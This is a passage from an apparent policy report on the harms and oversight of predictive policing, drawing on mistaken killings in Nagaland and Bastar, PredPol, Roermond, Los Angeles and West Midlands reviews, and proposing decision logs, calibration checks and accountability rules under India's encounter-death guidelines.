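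The government and the investigators agree that the men in the truck were not militants, but they disagree about how the mistake happened. Business Standard's *Nagaland firing incident a case of mistaken identity* reports that the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that soldiers had signalled the truck to stop and that it had tried to flee. According to Firstpost's *Botched Army operations in Nagaland*, the state's police chief said the soldiers had fired without challenging the men or confirming who they were. The army said its scouts had mistaken a hunting rifle and a dao, a local blade, for militants' weapons. The investigators replied that people in Nagaland commonly carry both. An army official argued that soldiers who had set out to kill would not have taken the two survivors to hospital. Taking them to hospital is some evidence against a plan to kill the miners, but it does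 not excuse firing before identifying them.

Most of that day's deaths came after the first shooting. Villagers confronted the soldiers over the bodies that evening, and seven more villagers and a soldier died in the violence that followed. Human Rights Watch's *India* reports that troops killed another person the next day, after protesters attacked an army camp. An estimate of the harm from a false alarm should therefore include the anger it causes.

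A forecast that locates a group to within 20 kilometres may be accurate enough to alert a camp, but at Oting the ambush was about 10 kilometres from where the militants were reportedly heading. A daily map would not have helped, because the relevant information was less than an hour old.

### Counting the dead in Bastar

Sarkeguda and Oting are unusually well documented. In most such operations the public learns only what officials announce, so even counting the victims is difficult. The People's Union for Democratic Rights (PUDR), a civil liberties group in Delhi, tried to count them for the final offensive against the Maoists in Bastar, a division of seven districts in southern Chhattisgarh. PUDR's *Reddening the Green* (2026) counts 607 deaths between January 2024 and March 2026.

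| | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged Maoists | 516 | 85% |
| Civilians | 55 | 9% |
| Security personnel | 36 | 6% |

PUDR took these figures from newspapers, mainly the Bastar edition of the Hindi daily Dainik Bhaskar. PUDR could not send investigators to Bastar and did not verify their reports. The newspapers relied mostly on the police and the government, so the table largely reflects how officials classified the dead.

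Some of those classifications are disputed. In May 2024 police said they had killed 12 Maoists, but relatives who came for the bodies denied that the dead were Maoists. In December 2024 police reported killing seven Maoists, and the Maoist party replied that only two were its members and the rest were villagers. Relatives and the party have reasons to deny membership, and police have reasons to assert it. The newspapers that PUDR monitored mentioned only three magistrates' inquiries and one judicial inquiry, and did not report the outcome of any of them.

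If one in ten of the alleged Maoists was in fact a civilian, the civilian death toll would be 107 instead of 55. Security forces did not kill all of the civilians counted, some of whom Maoists reportedly killed as informers.

Government figures reproduced by PUDR list 71 civilian deaths in 2024 alone, more than PUDR found in the whole 27 months, and none in 2025. The 2024 figures for encounters and Maoist deaths match those Bastar's police chief gave, so the series appears to cover the same region. PUDR's newspaper survey could have missed some deaths, but the government's count of zero for 2025, a year of heavy fighting, also needs an explanation.

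A death can also raise questions when the person did belong to the group. After a large operation in the Karregutta hills in 2025, police listed one of the dead as 19 and another as 20. Their parents told The Reporters' Collective that the two were 15 and 16. The parents who gave their son's age as 15 did not deny that he had joined the Maoists.

Death counts also leave out people who survive. In *India's Maoist crackdown leaves villagers grieving* (Bhat, 2025), Raje Oyam, a villager in Bastar, said that security forces stormed her house after mistaking it for a Maoist hideout, and that she was shot in the back while feeding her child. More than a year later, she could barely walk and could not farm or gather food in the forest. A neighbour said that villagers now hide indoors whenever police enter the area. An officer on patrol in the region denied that police target civilians, but said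 of such deaths that "sometimes it happens by mistake".

### What the government and police say

P. Sundarraj, the inspector general of police for Bastar, told Goyal in *Bastar IGP on ‘war’ on Maoists, Hidma as an ‘overrated figure’* that everyone killed at Karregutta was a Maoist. He acknowledged that civilians had died in crossfire in a few cases, but denied that police had ever recorded them as Maoists to keep their own record clean. He also said Maoists had killed more than 2,000 innocent tribal people in 30 years. Sundarraj may be right about recent operations, but officials said the people killed at Sarkeguda were Maoists, and a commission rejected that claim only seven years later.

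The government argues more broadly that the conflict has become much less deadly. The Press Information Bureau's *From Red Corridor to Naxal-Free Bharat* (2025) compares two decades across India.

| | 2004–2014 | 2014–2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent incidents | 16,463 | 7,744 | 53% |
| Civilian deaths | 4,766 | 1,495 | 69% |
| Security force deaths | 1,851 | 509 | 73% |

If security operations caused even part of that fall, they saved many lives, and a fair account has to weigh the harm from false alarms against that benefit. It is hard to say how much the operations contributed, because over the same years the government also built roads, opened police camps, put up phone towers and paid Maoists to surrender. The comparison mostly covers years before the offensive that PUDR studied, and it doesn't show how often police knew where a group was. Residents of Sarkeguda could have benefited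 from the fall in violence across India and still suffered far more than their share of the harm from these operations.

### When police miss the group

Misses attract less attention than false alarms because nobody holds an inquiry when police don't search a place. People living near a group that police have not found may face extortion, forced recruitment and mines.

In the Karregutta operation, the forces searched the right hills for 21 days but caught none of the senior Maoist leaders they were reportedly after. Thirty-one other people died. Sundarraj said some leaders had probably slipped through gaps in the cordon, and that even combing and surrounding a whole forest does not make it "100 percent secured". Eighteen members of the security forces were injured, most by explosives. One commando lost a leg, according to The Reporters' Collective.

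Villagers had been stepping on the Maoists' mines in the same hills for at least a year. Sunita Darra lost a foot in June 2024 while walking to a temple with about 130 neighbours. Bogulla Krishna, who has a wife and three daughters, lost a leg while collecting bamboo. Police in neighbouring Mulugu district counted six people injured and three killed in two years. A better forecast might not have prevented these casualties, since a mine stays in the ground after the group leaves. But failing to find a group can lead to casualties like these, and a commander who considers only the harm done by searches will overlook them.

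### Reprisals against supposed informers

A tip can endanger the person who gave it and people who never gave one. PUDR found 44 incidents in Bastar in which Maoists had allegedly attacked supposed informers or set off explosives. It does not give separate totals for the two, and the newspapers it relied on took most of the details from officials, so the number of killings over suspected tips is unknown.

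If a search party comes straight to a camp that only one hamlet knew about, the armed group can guess where the information came from without seeing a police file. It may then punish whoever went to market that week or has a cousin in the police. A narrower search spares other villages from a false alarm, but it can also expose the informant by making the source easier to guess.

A forecast could also lead a group to kill a villager for a tip that did not exist, though no such case is documented. Half or more of the Jharkhand forecast comes from past sightings, so it could send a patrol to a camp that nobody had reported, and the group would have no way to know this. The group might be slower to blame an informer if it knew that police used such a map, but nobody should rely on that.

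Keeping an informant's name off the map may not protect the informant if the tip describes a camp that only two families can see from their fields. Police can reduce the risk by searching several places on the same day, or by waiting until more people could have known about the camp. However, searching more places exposes more residents to false alarms, and waiting gives the group time to leave.

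Survivors can fear both sides. The Reporters' Collective describes a teenage boy, injured by a mine near Karregutta, who was living in hiding. He feared that police would detain him if they learned of his injury, and that the Maoists would punish him for talking. People in his position will probably not complain about a search or ask for compensation.

### Where PredPol's boxes fell

In American cities a false alarm usually brings a patrol car rather than a combing operation, but some neighbourhoods get far more false alarms than others. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo, examined 5.9 million PredPol predictions. Reporters had found about 7.8 million reports from 70 places on an unsecured server, and kept those from the 38 American city and county forces with at least six months of data. They then compared the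 marked boxes with census figures for the surrounding neighbourhoods.

The software more often predicted crime in neighbourhoods where more Black, Latino and low-income people lived. Neighbourhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and richer, and many went years without one. Fewer than one in 100 of the forecasts in Plainfield matched a reported crime. If the software did about as well elsewhere, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions also had the most false alarms.

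PredPol replied that its forecasts used crimes reported by victims. It criticised the reporters for relying on files found on the internet, but did not dispute that the files appeared to come from its software. Victims' reports are relevant, because a force should send more patrols where there are more victims. But reporting rates can differ between communities, as they did in Bogotá, so the reports may not show where there are more victims. The census comparison is also limited, because figures on race and income describe areas larger than a 500-by-500-foot box, and the people inside a box may differ from their neighbours.

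A prediction measures only exposure. If nobody acts on it, as mostly happened in Plainfield, residents may never notice. If officers patrol the predicted area, some residents may welcome them, while others may face more stops. Residents of neighbourhoods that the software rarely marks are spared those stops but could be losing protection.

Counts of what officers did are more informative than a map of predictions because they describe the burden directly. The Markup cites a Tampa Bay Times investigation of a person-based forecast in Pasco County, Florida, where deputies went to check on people on the sheriff's list more than 12,500 times. At least one in ten of those people were minors, and many of the young people had only one or two previous arrests.

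### Cars in Roermond

Police in Roermond, a Dutch city near the German border, used the movements of cars to pick out suspected thieves. Their Sensing Project ran from January 2019 to October 2020 (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021). Sensors in and around the city recorded the make, colour and route of passing cars, and the system gave each car a risk score. When a score was high enough to count as a "hit", police tried to stop the car and identify everyone in it (Amnesty International, *Wij ruiken onraad*, 2020).

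The project targeted what Dutch police call "mobile banditry", which includes shoplifting and pickpocketing by travelling groups. Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) concludes that the project amounted to automated ethnic profiling. Amnesty argued that the system mainly targeted people from eastern Europe, particularly Roma, and that the police's own crime figures did not justify that focus. A police spokeswoman replied that the project covered more than pickpockets, and that it was not predictive because a person always checked the data.

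The check could have prevented some mistaken stops, but it does not resolve the complaint about discrimination. An officer who reviews only the cars the system flags cannot correct for the thieves it missed. If the scoring rules give higher scores to eastern European cars, the officer will see those cars. Calling the project "not predictive" is also unconvincing, since police stopped cars to prevent future thefts.

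Sensors recorded the journey of everyone who passed them, and people in flagged cars also had to stop and identify themselves. Vice reports, citing Amnesty, that police entered investigations of flagged cars in their databases under "mobile banditry" even when the hit was false. An innocent family could therefore remain in a file about organised theft after the stop was over.

To judge how heavy the second burden was, an auditor would need the number of cars stopped, the nationality of the people in them and the share of stops that led to evidence of theft. If police stopped Romanian drivers ten times as often as Dutch drivers but found stolen goods in a smaller share of those stops, the scoring rules would be hard to defend.

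### Measuring the burden

A force can make the same kind of comparison for searches that follow a location forecast. The next table gives invented figures for one year of searches in two communities that one force covers.

| | Forest villages | Market towns |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Searches | 600 | 500 |
| Searches that found evidence of the group | 12 | 40 |
| People injured | 6 | 2 |
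| Complaints | 3 | 10 |
| **Searches per 1,000 residents** | 150 | 25 |
| **Share of searches that found evidence** | 2% | 8% |
| **Fruitless searches per 1,000 residents** | 147 | 23 |
| **Injuries per 1,000 searches** | 10 | 4 |
| **Complaints per 1,000 searches** | 5 | 20 |

Police made only slightly more searches in the villages, but a villager was six times as likely as a townsperson to face one. Officers carried out 49 fruitless searches in the villages for every useful one, compared with fewer than 12 in the towns. Townspeople complained four times as often per search, so someone who looked only at complaints would conclude that the towns were worse affected. Villagers may have complained less because officers treated them better, or because they live far from a police station and are afraid to go there.

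The lower success rate in the villages suggests but does not prove that police searched there on weaker evidence. Suppose 30 of the town searches followed an arrest in which the suspect gave an exact address, and all 30 found evidence. The other 470 town searches found evidence only 10 times, or 2%, the same as in the villages. An auditor should therefore compare searches that began with similar evidence, especially those based only on the map.

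The difference in injuries could easily be due to chance, because there were only eight in total. A force would need several years of data to tell whether its searches are more dangerous in one community than another. A single death still deserves its own investigation.

Officers should count only evidence connected with the group as a find. If they count any blade or hunting gun, they will report many successes in places where ordinary people carry them, as at Oting. Averages can also hide repeated searches, since 600 searches might mean 600 homes searched once or 100 homes searched six times. Auditors should report how many homes police searched more than once, along with the hours residents spent in detention, the property officers damaged and the working days people lost.

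These measures do not cover misses, so the force should also record attacks, extortion and mine injuries per 1,000 residents in each community, and whether the forecast had marked the place beforehand. A community might have few searches because the group is not there, or because the group is there but the forecast repeatedly misses it, which leaves residents exposed to the group.

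## Records and reviews a police force can use to check the system

Counts of searches, injuries and complaints show which communities a forecast affects most. To judge whether a particular search was justified, a reviewer also needs to know what the map showed that day, what went into it and why the commander acted on it. Police can't reliably reconstruct this afterwards, because the Jharkhand map changes every day and people who know how an operation ended tend to remember their reasons differently.

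### Before the operation

A decision log has one entry for each decision to act on a forecast or to override it. An override is a recorded decision by an officer not to follow the forecast, or to act where it did not point. Before anyone leaves the camp, the entry should contain:

- a copy of the map, with the time and the software version
- the sightings, tips and list of police camps used to make it, and who entered each one
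- the credibility weight, with a reason if anyone changed it
- for each tip, when the informant saw the group, when police heard about it, and whether the informant saw the group in person
- the chosen action, the evidence for it apart from the map, and the name of the officer who approved it

If the log includes the inputs, an analyst can rerun the model. If the result differs from the stored map, someone has changed a setting or an input. Officers should correct mistakes by adding a dated note and leaving the original in place, because a reviewer needs to see what the commander saw.

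The record of an alert to a camp needs only a line or two, with the map and inputs attached automatically, while a home search needs the full entry. Indian police already have to write down their grounds for searching without a warrant, so they could use the same text in that entry.

A small slip in a record can change a forecast's score. Sriram and colleagues write that police saw gang B on the last day of their records, but in the next sentence they write that the forecast captured gang C. Their map caption also names gang C. In a police log, a slip like this would credit one group's forecast with another group's sighting, so every sighting should have its own number.

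### After the operation

The leader of the party should complete the entry within a day. Besides the route, hours and finds that any patrol log needs, it should give the people stopped and the homes entered. A few fixed categories make results easier to compare:

1. The party saw the group and identified it.
2. It found fresh traces that it could link to the group.
3. It found traces that could be anyone's.
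4. It searched the whole area and found nothing.
5. It stopped early and had found nothing.

The last two need separate categories because an abandoned search is much weaker evidence that the group was absent.

Someone outside the police party should record deaths, injuries, detentions and damage, after speaking to residents where this is safe. If the party ends up somewhere other than its planned destination, as happened at Sarkeguda, the entry should give both the intended and actual locations, so that any harm on the way is still attributed to the operation.

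### What the Los Angeles inspector general could not find out

Los Angeles police had GPS devices in most of their patrol cars and well-designed software for displaying the results, yet basic questions could not be answered from their records. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) covers PredPol and Operation LASER, which combined a list of "chronic offenders" with zones for extra patrols. The civilian commission that oversees the department ordered the review.

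In 2018 the tracking system recorded 138,498 hours of police presence in the LASER zones. About half came from cars that were not in service, which were usually parked and empty. Three of the zones contained police buildings, and cars parked there accounted for up to a third of the total.

PredPol had two systems for tracking the time officers spent in the marked boxes, one based on GPS and the other on codes that officers entered when they arrived and left. In the Devonshire area, the GPS system recorded 901 hours and the codes recorded 3,877. In Harbor, the GPS system recorded 373 hours and the codes recorded 9. Because the two sets of figures differed so much, the inspector general did not compare patrol time with crime in each area.

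The average visit length was also misleading. In January 2019 the GPS system logged 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, lasting just over three minutes on average. But 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, and many of these were probably officers driving past. The system also recorded five visits of more than ten hours, during which the officers appeared to be working elsewhere.

The records of people were no better. The offender list used a tick-box to mark each person as active or inactive but gave no dates, so nobody could work out how long someone had been on it. About a third of the updates described arrests, but most of these did not show whether the programme had led to them. Another 79 appeared to use stock wording to report that officers had failed to find the person. The inspector general asked for the bulletins the programme was supposed to produce for a sample of 101 people,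 and received none for 42 of them. The department had no policy on how long to keep the bulletins.

The inspector general could not determine whether either programme had reduced crime. The main recommendations on places were that the department write formal guidelines for choosing LASER zones, keep police buildings out of marked areas and resolve the conflicts between the tracking systems. The inspector general also recommended that the department publish regular figures on use and results, and look for independent evaluators.

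The review and public criticism both contributed to changes. Police had suspended the offender database in August 2018, before the review was finished. In April 2019 the police chief, Michel Moore, decided to end the offender programme, according to Police Magazine (2019). Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* adds that the department planned to rework its strategies for high-crime areas. The department announced changes to PredPol that October, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported, and stopped using the software the following year.

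### Checking the credibility weight after a sighting

The Jharkhand model has a built-in check on the expert map. After police see a group, the model calculates what the map's credibility weight p should have been in light of where the group was:

updated weight = p × E ÷ (p × E + (1 − p) × D)

E is the probability per square kilometre that the expert map gave to the group's location, and D is the same figure from the data map. If the updated weight is higher than p, the expert map did better than the data map on that sighting.

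Suppose the expert map covers 962 square kilometres evenly, as gang A's did on the last day of the records. Every square kilometre of it then has a probability of 1/962, or about 0.00104. Suppose the data map gave the group's location 0.0004. With a starting weight of 0.5, the updated weight is

(0.5 × 0.00104) ÷ (0.5 × 0.00104 + 0.5 × 0.0004) = 0.72

With a starting weight of 0.1, the same sighting raises the weight to 0.22, which is more than double but still below 0.5. The expert map did equally well in both cases, giving the right place 2.6 times as much probability as the data map did. A force should therefore record this ratio as well as the updated weight, so that it can compare days with and without tips.

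The check also penalises vague maps. Gang B's expert map covered 1,737 square kilometres on the same day. If it had contained the group and the other figures had been the same, a weight of 0.5 would have risen only to 0.59.

If the group turns up outside the expert map, E is zero and so is the updated weight, p. The published procedure resets p to 0.5 or 0.1 every day. Without the reset, p would stay at zero under this formula, and a single surprise would permanently end the influence of the officers' rules. But the reset also means that an expert map can fail at every sighting and still start the next day with as much weight as before. Sriram and colleagues suggest that police use the results as feedback, so the check depends on someone reading them and changing the settings.

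One way to use the results is to ask which fixed weight would have made the whole set of sightings most probable. Suppose the expert map contains the group at some sightings, always with the ratio of 2.6, and misses it at the others. The best weight is then

(2.6 × share of sightings inside the expert map − 1) ÷ 1.6

| Sightings inside the expert map | Best credibility weight |
|---|---|
| 4 in 10 | 0.03 |
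| 5 in 10 | 0.19 |
| 6 in 10 | 0.35 |
| 7 in 10 | 0.51 |

In this example, the study's weight of 0.5 for days with a tip would be right only if the expert map contained the group about seven times in ten. Real ratios vary from sighting to sighting, so an analyst would need a computer to find the best weight, and should find it separately for days with and without tips. With only a dozen sightings of each kind, the estimate would be rough.

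Like the earlier test of the expert map, this check covers only days when police saw the group, so it mostly leaves out tips that failed.

### The monthly review

Police saw gang A about once every 26 days, so one month's score would usually depend on a single sighting. A monthly review should therefore add to running totals and focus mostly on things that happen more often, such as tips, overrides and missing log entries.

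**Calibration.** A forecast is well calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Suppose that for each of 20 sightings, the map gave its most likely 500 square kilometres a 60% chance of containing the group. The group should have been in that area about 12 times. Ten would be unremarkable, but five would suggest that the map's probabilities are much too high, because if the 60% were right, five or fewer would occur less than once in 500 such sets of sightings. A commander who relied on the 60% would have sent out search parties on much weaker evidence than they thought.

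A map can be well calibrated without helping anyone decide where to look. For example, it could give every box in Jharkhand the same tiny probability and be correct on average.

The analyst should also keep comparing the forecast with a simple baseline of circles drawn around recent sightings and covering the same amount of land. The comparison depends on the sightings where one method contained the group and the other did not. If, out of 30 sightings, both methods succeeded at 9, both failed at 12, only the forecast succeeded at 6 and only the circles succeeded at 3, then just nine sightings separate the two methods. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about half the time.

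A police force needs to score each kind of tip separately. In the invented figures below, a tip counts as confirmed if a thorough search finds the group, or fresh traces of it, within 10 kilometres of the named place.

| Kind of tip | Received | Searched | Confirmed | Confirmed per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One informant who saw the group | 40 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| One informant who heard about it | 60 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
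| Two informants who saw it separately | 10 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Two reports from one original source | 12 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

A circle of that size, placed at random in gang A's known range, would contain the gang about 6% of the time. The second-hand tips in this example are therefore no better than choosing a place at random. Two reports from one source did no better than a single first-hand report, although they would score two points under the Jharkhand formula. Reports from separate sources did much better, but with only eight searches, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

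Police in the example searched after fewer than half of the tips, presumably the most convincing ones. The other tips should stay in the table, marked as untested. Counting them as false would undervalue informants, and omitting them would hide how many tips police never checked.

A force can check officers' decisions to override the map by comparing patrols that followed it with patrols that officers sent elsewhere. Counting how often officers were right to cancel a patrol is of little use, because most patrols would have found nothing anyway. Suppose 200 patrols followed the map and 10 found fresh traces, while 50 went elsewhere and 5 found them. The patrols sent elsewhere succeeded twice as often, but a gap this large could easily be due to chance. If it persisted over several hundred more patrols, the officers would probably know something that the map left out, and the analyst should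 ask them what it was.

Reviewers can learn from officers' reasons for their decisions as well as from the results. If ten officers override the map because a bridge is gone, the analyst can update the map. If nobody overrides the map in hundreds of decisions, reviewers should check whether officers are approving operations without considering them.

### When to stop using the forecast

A force should decide before it starts what would make it stop, because people who have bought or built a system can usually find a reason to give it another month. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a force would have to choose its own:

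- After a death or serious injury in an operation that relied on the map, police stop using it for searches until someone outside the unit has examined the log.
- If more than 5% of a month's operations lack a complete entry, they stop until the records are complete again.
- If the forecast has not beaten the plain circles after 20 sightings, they use the circles.
- If there has been no reliable evidence for six months that a group still exists, the analyst stops mapping it.

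Statistical rules must allow for bad luck. Gang A was inside the forecast's most likely 500 square kilometres at 40% of its scored sightings. Even if the forecast stayed that accurate, the next five sightings would all fall outside that area about 8% of the time.

They are also slow. Twenty sightings of gang A would take about 17 months to collect, and twenty of gang C about three and a half years. If police can use the map until there is enough data to show that it is inaccurate, a poor forecast could guide searches for most of that time. Permission to use it for searches should expire, perhaps every six months, unless an independent reviewer finds enough evidence to renew it. Police could keep using it to alert camps in the meantime.

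### The West Midlands committee

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and its surroundings, has a standing committee to question its data projects. The force and its elected police and crime commissioner set it up in 2019, with members from law, computer science, community work and other fields. The committee can advise but cannot stop a project.

West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020) contains minutes from a morning in July 2020 when the committee considered several forecasts. The force's analysts proposed to predict knife crime over the next four weeks in areas of about one square kilometre. One member asked whether police would use the predictions to justify searches without suspicion under section 60. Another suspected that police already knew where the hot spots were. The committee declined to give advice until it had seen checks for bias in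 the data and an account of what officers would do in the marked areas. It sent back a similar forecast of violent crime for the same reasons.

At the same meeting, the analysts reported that they had dropped a model meant to predict violence from intelligence about community tensions, because the tension reports stayed fairly steady while violence rose. They tested this before building a tool on the reports, which could still be useful to officers for other purposes. The credibility weight of 0.5 for tips in Jharkhand has not been tested in this way.

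The committee also advised rejecting a national project that scored individuals on their risk of serious violence, after asking more than once why the model's accuracy was good enough and getting no clear answer. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, interviewed 26 people about the committee's work. A police interviewee said that the force had quoted an accuracy of 54%, but that the real figure was much lower because of a coding error. The force shelved the project partly because of the committee's objections. The committee had not found the error, but it was right to insist that even 54% was too low.

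In another case, the committee raised concerns about discrimination, and the force then removed from a reoffending model the records of stops and searches that had found nothing. One police interviewee said the model remained as accurate as before.

Oswald and colleagues also found serious gaps. Projects had no formal route back to the committee once police were using them, and no public document systematically recorded whether the force had followed the committee's advice. One member hoped that projects weren't going ahead without the committee's knowledge, but added, "I wouldn't want to put my house on it." Some police interviewees thought the committee interfered in operational decisions, while members said they couldn't judge a model without knowing how officers would use it. Marion Oswald both chaired the committee and led the evaluation, which makes the evaluation's criticism more convincing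 but is a reason to treat its praise with some caution.

The committee has since become a panel with a wider remit. Its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes a model that estimates the risk of serious harm in stalking cases. The panel worried about large numbers of false positives and false negatives, asked to see the model again after further development, and called for regular ethical audits. A second review before launch is useful, but it doesn't replace reviewing what happens once officers start using the model.

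A later failure in the same force involved Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, rather than a project of this kind. Copilot produced a false claim that entered police intelligence about supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Police used that intelligence to help justify banning the supporters from a match in Birmingham. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, had repeatedly told Parliament that the force had not used AI. The force later apologised and suspended the tool, according to OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026).

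The chief inspector of constabulary concluded that confirmation bias had influenced West Midlands Police's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans, and criticised the force's record keeping and failure to retain important information, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. The force's acting chief accepted the finding of bias, The Jewish Chronicle reports. The inspectorate, HMICFRS, had reviewed the force's documents and spoken to the Dutch commanders who policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam.

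A project committee is unlikely to catch one officer pasting a chatbot's answer into a report, but a log that names the source of every input would make that answer much easier to trace. Reviewers of a location forecast should also pick a few tips and sightings at random each month and follow each one back to the person who first reported it.

### Secrecy, missing records and rewards for kills

A complete log would be dangerous in the wrong hands, since it would show who informs on the group and where patrols go. Police can replace informants' names with codes and keep the list of names elsewhere. But at least one reviewer needs access to that list to check whether two codes belong to the same person or whether two informants got their story from the same neighbour.

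Secrecy also makes it easier to alter a log after something goes wrong. To guard against this, the unit can calculate a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short string of characters that changes if anyone edits the file, and send it to someone outside the unit. The fingerprint reveals nothing about informants or patrols, but that person can later use it to check whether anyone has altered the log.

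Missing records are harder to deal with, because an officer who fears blame may think it safer to leave an entry blank than to fill it in honestly. A force can reduce this temptation by treating a blank entry as a failure in its own right and a fruitless search as routine. It should also compare a sample of entries with GPS tracks, though someone has to check the GPS data too, as the parked cars in Los Angeles show.

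Even complete records can be wrong if nobody checks them. In July 2026 Washington's inspector general reported a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" in the controls on the city's police crime statistics from 2015 to 2025. According to Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, the inspector general did not allege fraud, but linked misclassified crimes to a 2013 decision to dissolve an independent unit that had reviewed the statistics. The inspector general recommended a permanent replacement with trained staff who could return reports to officers for correction. The police said they were increasing training and creating a data quality branch. A forecast trained and scored on such records would have the same errors in both its training data and its test data, though the audit did not examine a forecast.

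Rewards can also lead officers to falsify records deliberately. If a unit earns bonuses or promotions for arrests or kills, its officers have a reason to record anyone they shoot as a member of the group. In Colombia, for example, soldiers could earn leave, medals and promotion for killing guerrillas. In 2021 the country's Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court for crimes committed during the armed conflict, reported that soldiers had killed at least 6,402 people between 2002 and 2008 and falsely presented them as combat deaths.

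A false report of this kind would distort a location forecast in the way described for Sarkeguda, by counting as a sighting.

Police should not reward officers for contacts or kills that follow a forecast. An operation should count as a success only after someone outside the unit that carried it out has confirmed who the people were, using evidence other than the unit's own account. Until then, the analyst should leave the sighting out of the model and score the forecast both with and without it. If the forecast looks good only when unconfirmed sightings are included, the force doesn't yet have evidence that it works.

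## Who outside the police can hold the system to account

A police force that finds a mistake in its own records can discipline an officer or change a setting, but it cannot put anyone on trial and has little reason to publicise a failure. Courts, human rights commissions, regulators and legislatures can do more, but they first have to work out who was responsible. This is harder with a location forecast because so many people contribute to it.

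### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose an informant passes on a rumour, an officer records it as a first-hand report, a valley turns red on the forecast map, and a search party shoots a farmer there. Everyone who contributed to the shooting would have a partly true excuse.

| Who | Likely excuse | Duty that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who entered the tip | "I didn't order the search." | Record who saw what and when, and answer for false entries |
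| Commander | "The map marked the valley." | Write down the evidence apart from the map, and answer for the decision |
| Police force | "The commander misused the map." | Test the system, limit its uses and compensate people it harms |
| Developer | "It only gives probabilities, and police chose the settings." | Disclose error rates and untested uses, and give investigators access |
| Minister | "Operations are a matter for the police." | Approve the programme publicly and report its results to the legislature |

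When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to decide who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Part of the solution is to separate compensation from punishment. If police kill or injure someone who posed no threat, the force should pay compensation without requiring proof of which officer was at fault. Punishment should depend on what each person knew and could have done. The commander will often be most to blame, because he or she decides what the armed party does and can call off the operation. But if senior officers called an untested map accurate, they should share the blame.

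A police force cannot pass its duties to a software company. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered facial recognition software whose maker kept details of its training data secret. The court accepted that the company might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that the force still had its own duty to check the software for bias by race or sex, and had failed to do so. The developer's secrecy would be an even weaker excuse in Jharkhand, where one of the model's three authors is a senior police officer.

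### India's rules on encounter deaths

The main Indian rules come from the Supreme Court of India's *People's Union for Civil Liberties v. State of Maharashtra* (2014), usually called the PUCL case after the civil liberties group that brought it. The group had challenged 99 encounters in which Mumbai police killed about 135 people between 1995 and 1997. The court set 16 requirements, which bind police throughout India. These matter most for a forecast:

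- Police must record any intelligence or tip about serious crime, but may leave out the suspect's details and the place where the party is going.
- If an encounter follows and police shoot someone dead, they must register a first information report (FIR), the document that opens a criminal investigation, and send it to a court.
- The state's criminal investigation department or officers from another police station must investigate. Their supervisor must be at least one level above the head of the police party.
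- A magistrate must hold a separate inquiry into every death from police firing.
- Officers must surrender their weapons for forensic tests.
- Nobody involved may receive an instant gallantry award or early promotion.
- A family that suspects a breach may complain to the sessions judge, the senior criminal judge of the district.

The rules also cover grievous injuries "as far as possible".

The first requirement fits location forecasts badly, because police could argue that a map built from old sightings is neither intelligence nor a tip and leave it out of the record. Even when they record a tip, they may omit the destination, and without it an investigator can't tell whether the party went to the wrong place. Keeping the destination secret protects an operation for a few hours or days, and a sealed record that a judge could open after a death would protect it just as well.

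A more helpful part of the order requires investigators to look for "any pattern or practice" that may have brought about the death. That gives them a good reason to demand the map, its inputs and its past errors. Police should preserve these as they preserve the guns, because an analyst who updates the software after a shooting could destroy evidence.

The civil liberties group had asked for investigators attached to the human rights commissions. The court instead required an investigation by police officers from outside the station involved, so the investigation is not independent of the police as a whole.

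### How far police follow them

The most detailed official check concerns Assam, in north-east India, where police reported 171 encounters between May 2021 and August 2022, in which 56 people were killed and 145 injured. The Supreme Court of India's *Arif Md. Yeasin Jwadder v. State of Assam* (2025) shows how responsibility can also be lost between oversight bodies. Jwadder, a lawyer, complained to the National Human Rights Commission in July 2021. It transferred the complaint to Assam's state commission, which closed the matter because a petition was before the High Court. The High Court then dismissed the petition as premature. The Supreme Court told the state commission to start again nearly four years after Jwadder first complained.

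The evidence on compliance was mixed. Police had registered FIRs in all the cases before the court. Magistrates had held inquiries in several cases, but the records did not show inquiries in all of them. Police had considered forensic reports late. The judges found that several of Jwadder's examples were wrong or incomplete, and made no finding of bad faith. They still ruled that the state police could not fairly investigate the allegations, and ordered the commission to advertise for victims and keep their identities confidential.

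Jwadder said that police had registered the FIRs against the people they shot, not against the officers. If so, the number of FIRs is weak evidence that anyone investigated the shootings.

In Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, the Allahabad High Court found more basic failures in January 2026. LawStreet (2026) reports that nobody had taken a statement from a man injured in an encounter, and that a sub-inspector had first led the investigation although the rules require someone senior to the officers involved. *UP Cops Resort To Half Encounters To Get Fame, Appreciation* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports that the court made district police chiefs personally liable for contempt if their officers ignore the 2014 rules. The Wire adds that sessions judges can refer flagrant breaches to the High Court.

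That threat has not ended the problem. *Allahabad High Court Doubts Police Narrative Of Encounter, Orders CBI Probe* (Agrawal, 2026) reports that in August the same court questioned a recurring pattern in which officers escape unhurt while a single police bullet hits the accused, and ordered an inquiry by the Central Bureau of Investigation, a federal agency. Cases that reach a high court are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of encounters break the rules.

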